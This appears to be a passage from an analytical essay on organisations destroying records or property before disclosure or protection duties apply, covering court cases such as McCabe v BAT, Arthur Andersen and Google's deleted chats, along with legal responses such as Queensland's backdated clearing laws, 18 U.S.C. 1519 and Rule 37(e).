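In June 2015, former officials revealed that Downing Street, the prime minister's office, automatically deleted emails within three months unless someone saved them. A former permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, said the system had begun weeks before the Act took effect. The deletion period and start date match those of the Cabinet Office instruction, so the two may have been part of the same change. The government replied that the timing was a coincidence and that the system followed a National Archives recommendation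 on good records management (Dathan, 2015, *Downing Street accused of deliberate attempt to avoid freedom of information requests*). Maurice Frankel, director of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, thought the timing was a very strong sign that the system was connected to the Act.

A third possibility is that the National Archives gave proper advice because the Act was coming. The Act provided for a code of practice on how public bodies should keep, manage and destroy records, and departments had years to put their files in order before the first requests arrived. The timing would then be linked to the Act, but nobody need have meant to hide anything. The text of the advice would help to settle the question, especially if it recommended a three-month limit.

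The government certainly knew about the access law, because the law was its own, and the new deletion rule clearly departed from earlier practice. But there is only weak evidence that it singled out particular records, since the rule applied to every old email and told staff to keep the important ones. Storage costs plausibly explain deleting old email, but they are a less convincing reason for setting a limit as short as three months or asking officials to print what they wanted to keep.

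### Do access laws empty the archives?

A few striking cases can't show whether access laws generally lead officials to keep fewer records. British researchers have looked at this more broadly, mostly by asking about a "chilling effect", in which officials write less because the public may read it. Andrew Flinn and Harriet Jones put the worry into the title of a collection of essays they edited in 2009, *Freedom of Information: Open Access, Empty Archives?*

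*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover, drew heavily on interviews with officials. It found little evidence that the Act had made officials record less. Some officials thought that having no record of a decision would cause them more trouble than having to release one.

The House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Freedom of Information Act in 2012. Former ministers and senior civil servants told the committee that fear of disclosure discouraged frank written advice, but the committee concluded that it could not be certain the Act had this effect.

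Officials who admit to keeping things off paper are admitting to bad practice, so interviews may understate the problem. Politicians who dislike the Act have a reason to overstate the problem. Tony Blair, whose government introduced the Act, later called it his biggest regret. Officials also have other reasons to write less, such as fear of leaks.

Dathan quotes former Downing Street staff who give some support to each side. Sean Kemp, a former adviser to the deputy prime minister, said that some people deleted their emails almost daily and others avoided putting anything interesting in an email. Other former aides found the automatic deletion "hugely frustrating" because colleagues left meetings with different memories of what they had agreed. Losing records makes work harder for the people who need them, which is probably why most officials kept writing things down.

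This research mainly covers how officials behaved once the Act was in force, so it doesn't contradict the case reports. A department could have deleted its old email in December 2004 and then kept good records from January. A single purge of old files before the start date is easier to reconcile with the interviews than a lasting refusal to write things down.

### The paper trail of destruction

These cases came to light mainly because the destruction was itself documented. Fremont issues a certificate whenever it purges a city record, and KQED obtained lists of the destroyed files through a public records request. KQED learned of the Hayward union's proposal the same way. Inglewood and Long Beach needed a council vote to destroy records. In Downing Street, where deletion was automatic, former staff revealed how the system worked a decade later.

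The known cases overrepresent public bodies with formal procedures, because a police department that threw out its files without a certificate or a vote would not appear among them. Such a department might look better than Fremont. Even a documented purge can take time to become public. On 1 January 2019, Stoltze reported that Inglewood appeared to be the only city in California to have decided to erase large parts of its record of police shootings. Fremont had already destroyed 11 boxes of review-board files, some of them about shootings, but KQED did not report this until later that year.

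California has several hundred police agencies, so the few known purges could mean that early deletion was rare or that few people looked for it. To find out, researchers could use council agendas to count police departments' destruction requests in many cities, month by month from about 2015, and compare them with requests from finance or planning departments in the same cities. If police requests rose sharply in late 2018 and the others did not, a general clear-out of city archives could not explain the difference.

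Such a count would still miss any records deleted without a request. Months before its purge, Long Beach faced accusations that police staff had broken record-keeping laws by using a messaging app that deletes messages automatically. A review commissioned by the city found no evidence of illegal use. But automatic deletions never appear on a council agenda, and no clerk signs a certificate for them.

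## Companies that deleted before they could be made to disclose: court files

Court files hold the best evidence of why a company deleted its records, though only for companies that were sued. In discovery, a company must hand over internal memos, and the other side's lawyers can question its staff under oath about what a policy was for. Nobody could make Inglewood's police chief explain under oath why he wanted old files shredded in December 2018.

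Court files also usually lack what would be the most useful evidence, the legal advice companies received about their retention policies. Lawyers often help to write these policies, and their confidential advice is normally privileged, meaning that a court can't force the client to reveal it. In the best-known case about early deletion, the trial judge saw such advice, but an appeal court then ruled that he should not have.

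### British American Tobacco's retention policy

Rolah McCabe, who had smoked since she was 12, was 51 and dying of lung cancer when she sued British American Tobacco's Australian company (BAT) in October 2001. BAT replied that everything it had known about the risk of lung cancer and the difficulty of quitting was already public. The obvious way to check this was to look at its internal research. According to *Hired Guns and Smoking Guns* (Cameron, 2002), McCabe's solicitors expected discovery on the scale of an earlier case but received about 800 documents.

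In the earlier case, which a smoker named Phyllis Cremona brought in 1996, BAT's lawyers copied about 30,000 documents into a database and listed 11,600 of them as relevant. They also rated the documents from 1 to 5 by how much each could damage the company, with 5 meaning a "knockout blow". Cremona's solicitors asked to see only 200 documents. The case ended in March 1998, and BAT promptly destroyed the documents, the database, the summaries and the ratings.

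BAT had kept the material until then under what it called hold orders. Liberman and Flintoff (2019) explain in *Appendix 16.1 McCabe v British American Tobacco and its aftermath* that at least one smoker's lawsuit was pending in Australia at all times from November 1990 to March 1998, and that BAT suspended destruction throughout. When the last case ended, BAT lifted the hold and resumed applying its retention policy.

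The destruction therefore took place between lawsuits, more than three years before McCabe sued. But a claim like hers was foreseeable, which nobody disputed on appeal. In 1993 or early 1994, BAT had written to Australia's legal aid authorities urging them not to fund tobacco cases, partly because discovery would be so extensive.

The dispute was about motive. The trial judge, Justice Geoffrey Eames, accepted that the retention policy had some legitimate administrative uses, but found that its main purpose since 1985 had been to destroy damaging documents while appearing to do ordinary housekeeping. According to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited*, he also found that somebody had added wording to the policy to suggest an innocent intention, and that a law firm had advised BAT to place sensitive documents overseas or with other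 organisations so that BAT could say it did not possess them.

Eames also thought BAT had acted urgently in 1998. Cremona's solicitors had looked at less than 2% of the listed documents, and the next plaintiff might ask for more. Eames concluded that McCabe could no longer have a fair trial and struck out BAT's defence, so she won without having to prove BAT liable. A jury awarded her A$687,560 plus interest and costs.

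Much of Eames's evidence came from BAT's lawyers. BAT had defended its conduct by attaching two letters of legal advice to a sworn statement. Eames ruled that it could not rely on some of its legal advice and keep the rest from the same period secret, and he ordered it to hand over more.

### Why the appeal court reversed, and what emerged later

In December 2002 Victoria's Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the judgment. It held that BAT had not given up its privilege, so Eames should not have based his criticism of the lawyers on those documents. It also saw nothing in the policy, or in the lawyers' part in writing it, to suggest a hidden purpose.

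The court then set a demanding test, which Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* summarises. When a company destroys documents before a lawsuit begins, a judge may do more than draw an adverse inference only if the destruction was an attempt to pervert the course of justice or, possibly, a contempt of court. McCabe's lawyers had alleged neither. The court ordered a new trial, but McCabe had died about six weeks earlier. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003 and declined to say whether the test was correct.

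Cameron, in *The Duty to Preserve Documents Before Litigation Commences*, finds it hard to understand how the two courts reached opposite views of the same policy. They may have differed partly because the appeal judges set aside some of the evidence that had persuaded Eames.

In July 2003, a newspaper reported the sworn statement of Frederick Gulson, company secretary and in-house lawyer at BAT's predecessor in 1989–90. He later testified in the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco industry. Gulson said the written policy was worded to require the destruction of documents at set times, whether they were helpful or harmful, because a court might one day read the policy. He said he had learned its real purpose from the group's lawyers. On a visit to the company's research library, he was alarmed to find reports on addiction and disease that should already have been removed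 under the policy.

The American judge, Gladys Kessler, found Gulson credible. After also reviewing many documents, she concluded that companies in the BAT group had destroyed evidence to keep it out of litigation. She specifically mentioned the erasure of a litigation database as soon as a hold was lifted.

Gulson's testimony is good evidence of why the policy existed, but only indirect evidence of why BAT applied it to the Cremona documents in 1998, because he had left by the end of 1990. Kessler's conclusion covers both the reason for the policy and the reason BAT applied it to those documents.

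Australian courts came close to the same conclusion but did not finally reach it. In 2006 Judge Jim Curtis heard a dispute in which the company Brambles wanted BAT to share the cost of compensating a worker's widow. Curtis found, on the evidence so far, that BAT had adopted the 1985 policy for the purposes of a fraud, so privilege no longer protected the related legal advice (Tobacco Control Laws). The companies settled within weeks. SourceWatch's *British American Tobacco's 'Document Retention Policy'* quotes BAT as saying neither side paid anything.

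Five years later, in *British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited v Laurie & Ors* (2011), the High Court of Australia barred Curtis from hearing another smoker's case because his earlier finding might make him appear biased. The court did not decide whether that finding was correct. McCabe's family reached a confidential settlement with BAT that March.

### Arthur Andersen and the weeks before the subpoena

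Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in late 2001. Andersen's shredding lasted weeks, while BAT's policy had run for years. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) records the timing almost day by day.

At a training meeting on 10 October, a partner urged 89 employees, including ten who worked on Enron, to follow the firm's retention policy. He said that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great", because anything that might have been of interest would be "gone and irretrievable". Two days later, an in-house lawyer suggested reminding the Enron team about the policy.

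On 16 October Enron announced a charge of about $1 billion against its earnings. By the 19th Andersen had a copy of a letter showing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Enron. The next day the lawyer told the firm's Enron crisis team to make sure they followed the policy. Staff continued shredding until the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena, a legal demand for its records, on 8 November. The next morning a secretary told colleagues to stop because the firm had been "officially served".

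In early October a claim was arguably foreseeable. By 19 October Andersen almost certainly had a duty to preserve relevant records, and its own policy also required it to. The policy prohibited destroying related information when litigation was threatened, and told staff to give notice internally when an investigation was likely. Employees were repeatedly told to follow the part of the policy that called for destruction, but they treated the subpoena as the point to stop.

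A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm sincerely believed it was acting lawfully, as long as it meant to "impede" the government's fact-finding.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005, remarking on "how little culpability the instructions required" (eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005)). To persuade someone "corruptly", a person must know that they are doing wrong. Impeding the government is not enough, because people often do so innocently; the Court gave the example of a mother who suggests that her son use his right to stay silent. The person must also foresee a particular official proceeding, though it need not have begun.

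The reversal was not an acquittal, and a properly instructed jury might well have convicted, because the firm kept shredding documents for almost three weeks after it learned of the SEC's letter. The partner's remark at the training meeting is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was made to a general audience before the letter arrived. Prosecutors did not retry the case, and by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

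### Google's disappearing chats

At Andersen, people had to carry paper to a shredder. At Google, messages disappeared unless somebody chose to keep them.

Google switched its internal messaging to "off the record" by default in 2008, when it faced several lawsuits and regulators were examining its planned advertising deal with Yahoo. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that executives had warned staff in a confidential memo that regulators or competitors might seize on careless remarks. The executives advised employees to avoid sarcasm and speculation. Under the new default, most chats were deleted within a day.

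In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store. Google told the relevant employees to preserve evidence but left their chat history off and let them decide which conversations to save. In court papers collected in Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rules do not require perfection, and that Epic had a "massive corpus" of emails and other documents. At a hearing in January 2023, Judge James Donato objected that Google had left preservation to each employee and never monitored them.

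That March, Donato ruled that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation. He ordered Google to pay the other side's legal costs for pursuing the matter, and in December he told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found that Google had an unlawful monopoly (Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store and Google Play* (2023)). Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so we can't tell how much the instruction mattered. A federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 2025.

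Two other judges criticised the same practice but did not punish it. Amit Mehta, who heard the US government's case about Google's search engine without a jury, ruled against the company in August 2024. He did not sanction Google for the lost chats because a sanction would not have changed his conclusions, but he warned that companies rely on employees to preserve evidence at their own risk. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in a case about online advertising. She thought its conduct might well deserve a sanction, but she had already found it liable on the surviving evidence and saw no need to assume anything about the lost evidence.

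This approach makes sense for deciding a single case, but it is a weak deterrent. The judge doesn't need an adverse inference if the surviving evidence is enough to prove the claim, and if it isn't enough, the other side may never learn what evidence it lost. The expected penalty P in the model of record deletion was therefore small. Google still lost all three cases, because many damaging emails and documents survived.

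In 2008 nobody had brought these claims, and a company could lawfully choose to keep chats for only a day. Once Epic sued, Google had to preserve relevant chats, but the default setting kept deleting them until early 2023, when the company changed it for employees under a legal hold. The 2008 memo is unusually direct evidence of motive because executives wrote it to explain their decision to staff. They were worried about what lawsuits might reveal, though they said they feared that people would misread careless remarks, not discover wrongdoing.

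### The allegations about Meta's research on young users

A company can avoid having to delete a damaging study by never carrying it out. In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had done this with research on children. Their claim, as summarised in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, is that Meta "censored, blocked, and even required the deletion of" research into harm to young people, including users of its virtual-reality headsets.

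Two of them testified to a US Senate subcommittee that month. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) says she led research on youth safety in virtual reality and concluded that Meta had no interest in putting users' safety first. Her former colleague Jason Sattizahn made the most specific allegation. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025) reports his account of an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy described sexual propositions from strangers on Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's specific allegations.

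Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had assembled a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said privacy rules require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, calls the company's response "dishonest, at best".

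Privacy could well explain deleting a recording that contained details about a young child. It does not obviously explain leaving the allegations out of the report, since a researcher could have described them without identifying anyone. There may have been another reason, such as doubt about the account's accuracy. The figure of 180 studies shows that Meta did not stop all such research, but it doesn't show which proposals managers turned down or what they removed from the studies they approved.

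These are accusations by former insiders, and the Senate hearing did not test them as a trial would. In October 2025 a Washington, D.C., judge hearing the city's lawsuit over young users held that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings. She relied on an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud, much as Curtis had in Australia. Her ruling did not decide whether the six employees were right.

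It is hard to tell whether the alleged conduct came before Meta had a duty to keep records. Families began suing the company in 2022 over harm to young users of its social networks, so by then it could foresee claims about virtual reality too. If Meta deleted recordings after that, it may already have had a duty to keep them. But a legal hold could not preserve the findings of a study that managers blocked, because the study never produced any.

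### How companies defend retention policies

Companies that delete records say they do so for ordinary reasons, usually cost. BAT spent about A$2 million on discovery in the Cremona case, and the other side asked for 200 documents. If every company that expected to be sued had to keep everything that might be relevant, a manufacturer of a risky product could never throw anything away. The Court of Appeal gave weight to this concern when it spoke of balancing a company's right to manage its own documents against a litigant's right to see them. *To shred or not to shred*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, interprets the decision as lifting the burden of keeping documents indefinitely.

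Cameron replies that electronic storage has weakened the argument from cost. This is true of warehouse space, but lawyers still have to search and review what a company keeps, and much of BAT's money went to that work. Cost also can't explain everything BAT destroyed in 1998, because this included the index and summaries, which it had already paid for and which would have made the next round of discovery cheaper.

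Privacy is a better reason for deleting chats and interviews than for deleting laboratory reports. People use workplace chat to mention illnesses and complain about colleagues, and few expect a stranger's lawyer to read it.

Google's worry about stray remarks is the most candid defence, because making it means admitting that the aim is to keep some material out of court. A jury could take a meaningless joke about crushing a competitor seriously. However, automatic deletion also removes accurate admissions and the surrounding conversation that could have shown a remark was a joke. Employees can also explain sarcastic messages when testifying. The defence would be hard to apply to BAT, whose lawyers had read the documents and rated them by how much harm they could do.

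### How courts tell routine from purpose

Judges start with what the company could foresee. Cameron compares three situations. A company that has heard from a likely plaintiff should clearly keep the relevant documents. So should one that has had no warning of a particular claim but sells a dangerous product and has faced similar lawsuits before, as BAT had. A company with a harmless product and no history of claims can go ahead with its annual clear-out, even if an unexpected lawsuit later makes those papers important. Cameron accepts that the plaintiff in that lawsuit may have no remedy.

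A long-standing routine of destroying records does not always protect a company. Wet 'n Wild, an American water park, destroyed all its first-aid records at the end of every season. A visitor who broke his hip there in 1989 sued two years later and asked about earlier falls, but the park had already destroyed the records. The trial court accepted that the park had followed its usual practice. An appeal court disagreed in 1997, because the park destroyed the records before the deadline for suing over the injuries they described had passed. The court thought this schedule looked "deliberately designed" to keep the records out of lawsuits, and said that the park must accept an adverse inference.

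The decision is useful because a judge can apply it without a memo or confession, by comparing how long a company keeps a record with how long somebody could need it. The method is less reliable as proof of motive, since a manager might clear out records every year for convenience without having heard of the deadline.

Courts also look at who wrote the policy. Lawyers have good reasons to be involved, such as making sure the company keeps the records the law requires. Cameron suggests that suspicion is more reasonable when the lawyers specialise in litigation, as many of BAT's did, and that it also depends on what they advised.

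A company's conduct once a duty to preserve begins can be more revealing than its retention policy. A company with an ordinary policy should have no difficulty suspending it. Andersen kept shredding after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and Google left its default in place for more than two years after Epic sued. BAT did suspend destruction while cases were pending, which counts in its favour but also shows that it knew which documents mattered when it lifted the hold.

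Judges disagree about whether they need to establish motive. Eames was concerned mainly with whether McCabe could still have a fair trial. He relied partly on a 1977 American decision, which held that a court may penalise a party that deliberately makes itself unable to comply with a later order to produce evidence. The Court of Appeal asked instead whether BAT had attempted to pervert the course of justice. It took this test from criminal law but required only the civil standard of proof.

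Cameron and Liberman (2003), in *Destruction of Documents Before Proceedings Commence*, criticise the appeal court's test. They argue that a civil court should focus on how the loss of documents affects the case before it, and leave punishment to separate proceedings. Otherwise, they warn, the time before a lawsuit becomes a "window of opportunity" to destroy documents that discovery would cover. Their approach would protect plaintiffs better but, unlike the appeal court's test, could penalise a company that deleted records innocently. Victoria's parliament took a position closer to Eames's in 2006, when it gave judges wider powers to deal with missing documents.

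## Laws written to stop destruction in advance

When a company shreds records before anyone sues, a court can consider the matter only after the records are gone, but legislators can act earlier. They can backdate a new rule so that nobody gains by rushing to beat it, or penalise destruction even before there is a lawsuit or investigation. After panic clearing preceded one vegetation law, Queensland tried backdating the next one.

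### Backdated clearing rules in Queensland

Queensland relaxed its land-clearing laws in 2013, and Labor won office in 2015 promising to restore them. On 17 March 2016 it introduced the *Vegetation Management (Reinstatement) and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2016*. The bill would have protected older regrowth on freehold and Indigenous land and stopped landholders from clearing native vegetation to grow crops under a category called "high value agriculture". These restrictions were to apply from the day the bill was introduced, before parliament had voted on it.

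The bill called the time between its introduction and its final approval the interim period. If a landholder cleared protected vegetation during this period, the head of the department had to issue a restoration notice ordering the landholder to repair the damage, and could require the landholder to restore other land as well. The clearing would not have been an offence, and the state would pay no compensation. The department also had to publish a map of the areas it proposed to protect, so that landholders could check their properties.

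The bill did not change earlier permits, and the department would still decide applications made before 17 March under the old law. Later applications to clear land for high value agriculture would have no effect.

Officials worried that landholders would rush to have property maps certified, as well as clear land early, before the law changed. A landholder can ask the state to certify a map that locks in part of the land as "category X", where the clearing law does not apply, and can then fell the trees years later. The department told the Agriculture and Environment Committee (2016), which examined the bill for parliament, that any suggestion of a change in the law had previously set off both early clearing and a rush for these maps.

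The committee could not reach a majority on whether parliament should pass the bill. Queensland Legislation (2016), the state's official register, records that the bill failed on 18 August 2016. The proposed rule never became law, so landholders who had cleared during those five months owed nothing, although others had obeyed it by holding back.

Labor won again in 2017 and introduced a similar bill on 8 March 2018. This one passed, and the interim period lasted two months, until 9 May. The Queensland Parliament's *Vegetation Management and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2018* (2018) again did not make interim clearing an offence and ruled out compensation. It made restoration notices optional but nearly tripled the maximum fine for ignoring one.

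### Why backdating removes the reason to hurry

In the earlier example, development is worth 100 to the landowner, the permitted use is worth 20, and acting early costs 15. If a bill restricting all such land has a 60% chance of passing and would not be backdated, waiting carries an expected loss of 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48, so it is well worth paying 15 to clear the land first.

If the state always enforces a backdated rule, an owner gains nothing by clearing land during the interim period. If the bill passes, the owner has to restore the land, and if it fails, the owner could have cleared it later at a better time. The owner wastes the 15 either way, so the bill's chances of passing no longer affect whether to clear early.

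Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. If the state caught 70% of interim clearing, the owner would escape the restriction only 30% of the time. The expected gain would be 0.3 × 48 = 14.4, which is less than 15 even before counting the cost of restoration.

However, backdating the law to the day the bill was introduced could only remove the incentive to act early from that day, so it shortened the anticipation period but did not end it. On 5 October 2017, five months before the second bill, the Queensland Government had promised new clearing laws if Labor won the election (Queensland Government, 2017). The Queensland Government's *Vegetation Management and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2018 Explanatory Notes* (2018) acknowledge that requests for maps and certain applications had already risen after media reports of possible changes. Landholders who applied in time kept the benefit of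 the old law.

A government can impose a rule without warning, as Queensland did when it froze permit applications in 2003, but the public then has no chance to debate the rule before it applies.

### What clearing did meanwhile

The state measures clearing by satellite in years that run from August to August.

| Year | Woody vegetation cleared | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 395,000 hectares | First bill introduced in March 2016 |
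| 2016–17 | 356,000 hectares | First bill defeated in August 2016 |
| 2017–18 | 392,000 hectares | New laws promised in October 2017, backdated to March 2018 |

The 2015–16 figure was the highest since 2003–04, according to the Queensland Government's *Land clearing impact on woody vegetation* (2017). The later figures come from a more recent edition of the same series, *Land clearing impact on woody native vegetation*.

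Clearing was therefore highest in the two years when landholders had reason to fear a tighter law, but this is only weak evidence of a rush. About seven months of each of those years fell before the bill was introduced, so the totals can't show whether landholders cleared quickly beforehand, ignored the threat of restoration notices, or stopped once the interim period began. Clearing had also been rising for years, from about 78,000 hectares in 2009–10 to 296,000 in 2013–14. As with the earlier surges, rainfall and farm prices could explain part of the change.

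Recorded clearing was high in the first full year after the 2018 Act, but this does not necessarily mean the law failed. The Queensland Government's *2018–19 SLATS Report* found that clearing had affected 680,688 hectares. That total isn't directly comparable with those for earlier years, because the state had switched to more detailed satellite images and the total includes land that was only partly cleared. According to an expert panel convened by the Queensland Government, about 71% of the clearing was on category X land, where the Act did not generally restrict clearing.

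By 2023–24 the total area cleared had fallen to 274,616 hectares, about 60% below 2018–19 (the *2023–24 SLATS Report* gives both figures on a similar basis). The Act may have contributed, but the fall is weak evidence of whether backdating worked. A better test would compare monthly clearing before and after 8 March 2018, separately for newly protected land and category X land. A count of restoration notices issued for interim clearing would also show whether landholders had much reason to take the threat seriously.

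### Emergency protection for buildings

A backdated rule covers everyone at once. A narrower power in English planning law lets a local council protect a single building within hours.

Britain's best-known pre-emptive demolition is that of the Firestone tyre factory, a 1928 Art Deco building on the Great West Road in west London. In August 1980 the government was about to list the factory, which would have made it an offence to demolish it without consent. The owner, the conglomerate Trafalgar House, lawfully had it demolished over the bank holiday weekend, when government offices were closed. A wish to redevelop the site would explain the demolition but not its timing. The timing makes an evasive motive likely, though a memo showing what the company knew about the listing would be better evidence.

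Under section 3 of the Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990, a council that thinks an unlisted building has special architectural or historic interest and is in danger may serve a building preservation notice. The law then treats the building as listed for up to six months while the government decides whether to list it. In an urgent case, an official can attach the notice to the building. The council doesn't have to prove that the owner is trying to avoid a listing.

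Councils already had a version of this emergency power in 1980, but nobody used it in time to save the Firestone factory. The power works only if an official learns of the danger before demolition starts.

Cost was another obstacle, and a council with a small budget might well hesitate. If the government decided not to list the building, the owner could claim compensation from the council for losses caused by the notice, including damages owed to a contractor whose work had to stop. Parliament removed this right in England through the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023. Councils there are now freer to act, but an owner whose building is not listed bears the cost of the delay.

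Owners in England can also end the uncertainty themselves by applying for a certificate of immunity, which guarantees that the government will not list the building for five years. This works like the "bird letter" that Texas landowners could obtain, and it has the same drawback. The application prompts an inspection, and the inspectors may decide that the building deserves to be listed.

### Losing federal aid

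In the United States, a federal agency must consider how a project would affect historic places before it funds or licenses the project. A developer could avoid this review by demolishing a historic mill before applying for a federal permit.

Congress responded in 1992 with section 110(k) of the National Historic Preservation Act, now section 306113 in the U.S. Code's *National Park Service and Related Programs*. It bars agencies from giving a loan, permit, licence or other assistance to an applicant who intentionally and significantly harmed a historic property "with intent to avoid" the Act's review. It also covers one who had the legal power to prevent the harm but let it happen. The agency can still help such an applicant if it consults the federal Advisory Council on Historic Preservation and then decides that the circumstances justify it (FindLaw's *Anticipatory demolition* reproduces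 the exception).

The section has no start date, so it covers demolition long before the application. It also addresses the incentive to demolish early. During the review, an agency must consider a historic building but doesn't have to save it, so a developer who leaves the mill standing may still get permission to demolish it. Demolishing it first avoids some delay and expense but risks losing the whole grant or permit.

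The law has two weaknesses. It does not deter an owner who never needs federal money or permission. It also requires the agency to find that the applicant meant to avoid the review, and a developer can usually point to another reason, such as a leaking roof, an insurance bill or complaints about trespassers.

There appears to be no published count of how often agencies have refused aid under the section. The statute requires an agency to consult the Advisory Council only when it wants to give the aid anyway, so an outright refusal may leave no central record. Even a complete count would miss the people the section was meant to influence, owners who left a building alone because they hoped for a grant.

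### Crimes committed before any investigation

Arthur Andersen's shredding exposed a gap in American criminal law, which Congress tried to close in 2002 with 18 U.S.C. 1519. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of a federal agency's business. It also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

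Courts have read this statute broadly. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), guards at a privately run jail had falsified reports about the use of force on a detainee. They argued that no federal investigation existed or was likely when they wrote the reports, but the appeals court held that the statute requires neither. In *United States v. Kernell* (2012), another appeals court upheld the conviction of a student who had deleted evidence from his computer before the FBI contacted him. He had broken into the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for vice-president. His intent was unusually easy to prove because he had written online that he was worried about the FBI.

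In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited the statute to objects used to record or preserve information. It overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard to stop federal officials from measuring them. A landowner who fells a forest to frustrate an agency therefore doesn't violate the statute.

It is less clear how far the statute covers people who fear a new disclosure rule. Kernell feared an investigation into something he had already done, whereas a company that deletes its safety tests because Congress may one day require firms to publish them has no investigation in mind. A prosecutor could argue that the company intended to influence a federal agency's future work, but that argument would stretch the statute well beyond these cases.

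Victoria's Crimes (Document Destruction) Act 2006, passed after the McCabe litigation, makes it a crime to destroy a document to prevent its use as evidence in a legal proceeding, including one that might start in the future. The person must know that the document is, or is reasonably likely to be, needed as evidence. The maximum prison sentence is five years. A company can also be guilty if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the intention to destroy evidence, so prosecutors don't always need to find a single executive who had that intention.

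The Victorian offence covers ordinary civil lawsuits, including claims like McCabe's, while the American one covers only federal matters. But the Victorian offence requires the person to know that the document is reasonably likely to be needed in court, whereas American courts don't require an investigation to be likely. Neither law clearly covers the director of the invented inspection office, because the access law is a state or local matter and a reporter's request for files is not a legal proceeding. The director would be guilty under the Victorian law only if he knew the notebooks were likely to be needed in court and shredded them for that reason.

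It is hard to tell whether either law has reduced early destruction, because a manager's decision not to shred a file leaves no trace. Automatic deletion is particularly hard to prosecute. Prosecutors must connect the loss of a record to a person's intent, but whoever set a system to delete everything after 90 days may have done so years ago and since left.

### Missing electronic evidence

The rules of evidence affect deletion by changing what happens in court when a record is missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, covers the loss of electronic information that a party should have preserved for a current or anticipated lawsuit. It applies only if the information was lost because the party did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and if it cannot be restored or replaced.

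If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as allowing extra evidence about the loss or making the party that lost the information pay legal costs. The judge may impose harsher measures only if that party acted "with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell jurors that they may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the party.

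Before 2015, some federal courts allowed the adverse inference for mere negligence. The drafters thought this encouraged companies to keep far too many records. That concern is reasonable, but the 2015 change also made automatic deletion safer for a company with something to hide. Google's executives explained their chat setting in a memo, but many companies with the same setting would leave no evidence of intent.

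The rule also doesn't cover records deleted before anyone could reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. It only sets out the consequences of breaching a duty to preserve records and doesn't create that duty.

### How the designs compare

In the last column of the table, C_D is the cost to an owner of acting early, and P is the expected penalty for deleting a record.

| Design | When the duty starts | Is proof of intent required? | Those who kept the thing | Term it changes |
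|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland's backdated rules | The day the bill is introduced | No | Face the new restrictions without compensation | Cuts the loss avoided by clearing early and adds restoration to C_D |
| Building preservation notice | When the council serves the notice | No | Cannot demolish for up to six months without consent | Raises C_D |
| Section 110(k) | No fixed date; covers acts before any application | Yes | Remain eligible for aid after a review | Adds lost aid to C_D |
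| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Before any investigation exists | Yes | May have to hand over their records | Raises P |
| Victoria's 2006 Act | When the person knows a proceeding is reasonably likely to need the document | Yes | May have to produce their records in court | Raises P |
| Rule 37(e) | When a party should anticipate a lawsuit | Only for the harshest measures | Must hand over what is relevant | Cuts the loss avoided by deleting |

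Requiring proof of intent greatly changes these terms. The director of the inspection office expected to avoid a loss of 0.8 × 0.25 × 200 = 40 by shredding notebooks, at a cost of 25. Suppose an adverse inference would add a loss of 100 whenever someone needed a missing notebook. If courts always drew the inference, shredding would avoid a loss of only 0.8 × 0.25 × (200 − 100) = 20, and the director would keep the notebooks. If the other side could prove intent only one time in four, the average loss from the inference would fall to 25. Shredding would then avoid a loss of 0.8 × 0.25 × (200 − 25) = 35, and the director would shred them.

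Dropping the intent requirement would deter more deletion, but it would also punish an office that lost its notebooks in a flood. Queensland could drop the requirement because a restoration notice is not a criminal conviction and landholders rarely clear large areas by accident.

These laws do little for people who keep what they could have destroyed. A landholder who left the trees standing is worse off than a neighbour who cleared before the start date. Safe Harbor agreements instead protected landowners with woodpeckers on their property from new restrictions. A government could combine these agreements with a penalty for early destruction.

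### The fairness objection

Under Queensland's Legislative Standards Act 1992, laws should not adversely affect people's rights retrospectively. The government conceded that both clearing bills arguably breached this principle. Farm groups, property groups and the Queensland Law Society told the committee in 2016 that backdating was punitive and unjust. Property Rights Australia objected that an official could issue a restoration notice without a trial, on a reasonable belief that someone had cleared land unlawfully.

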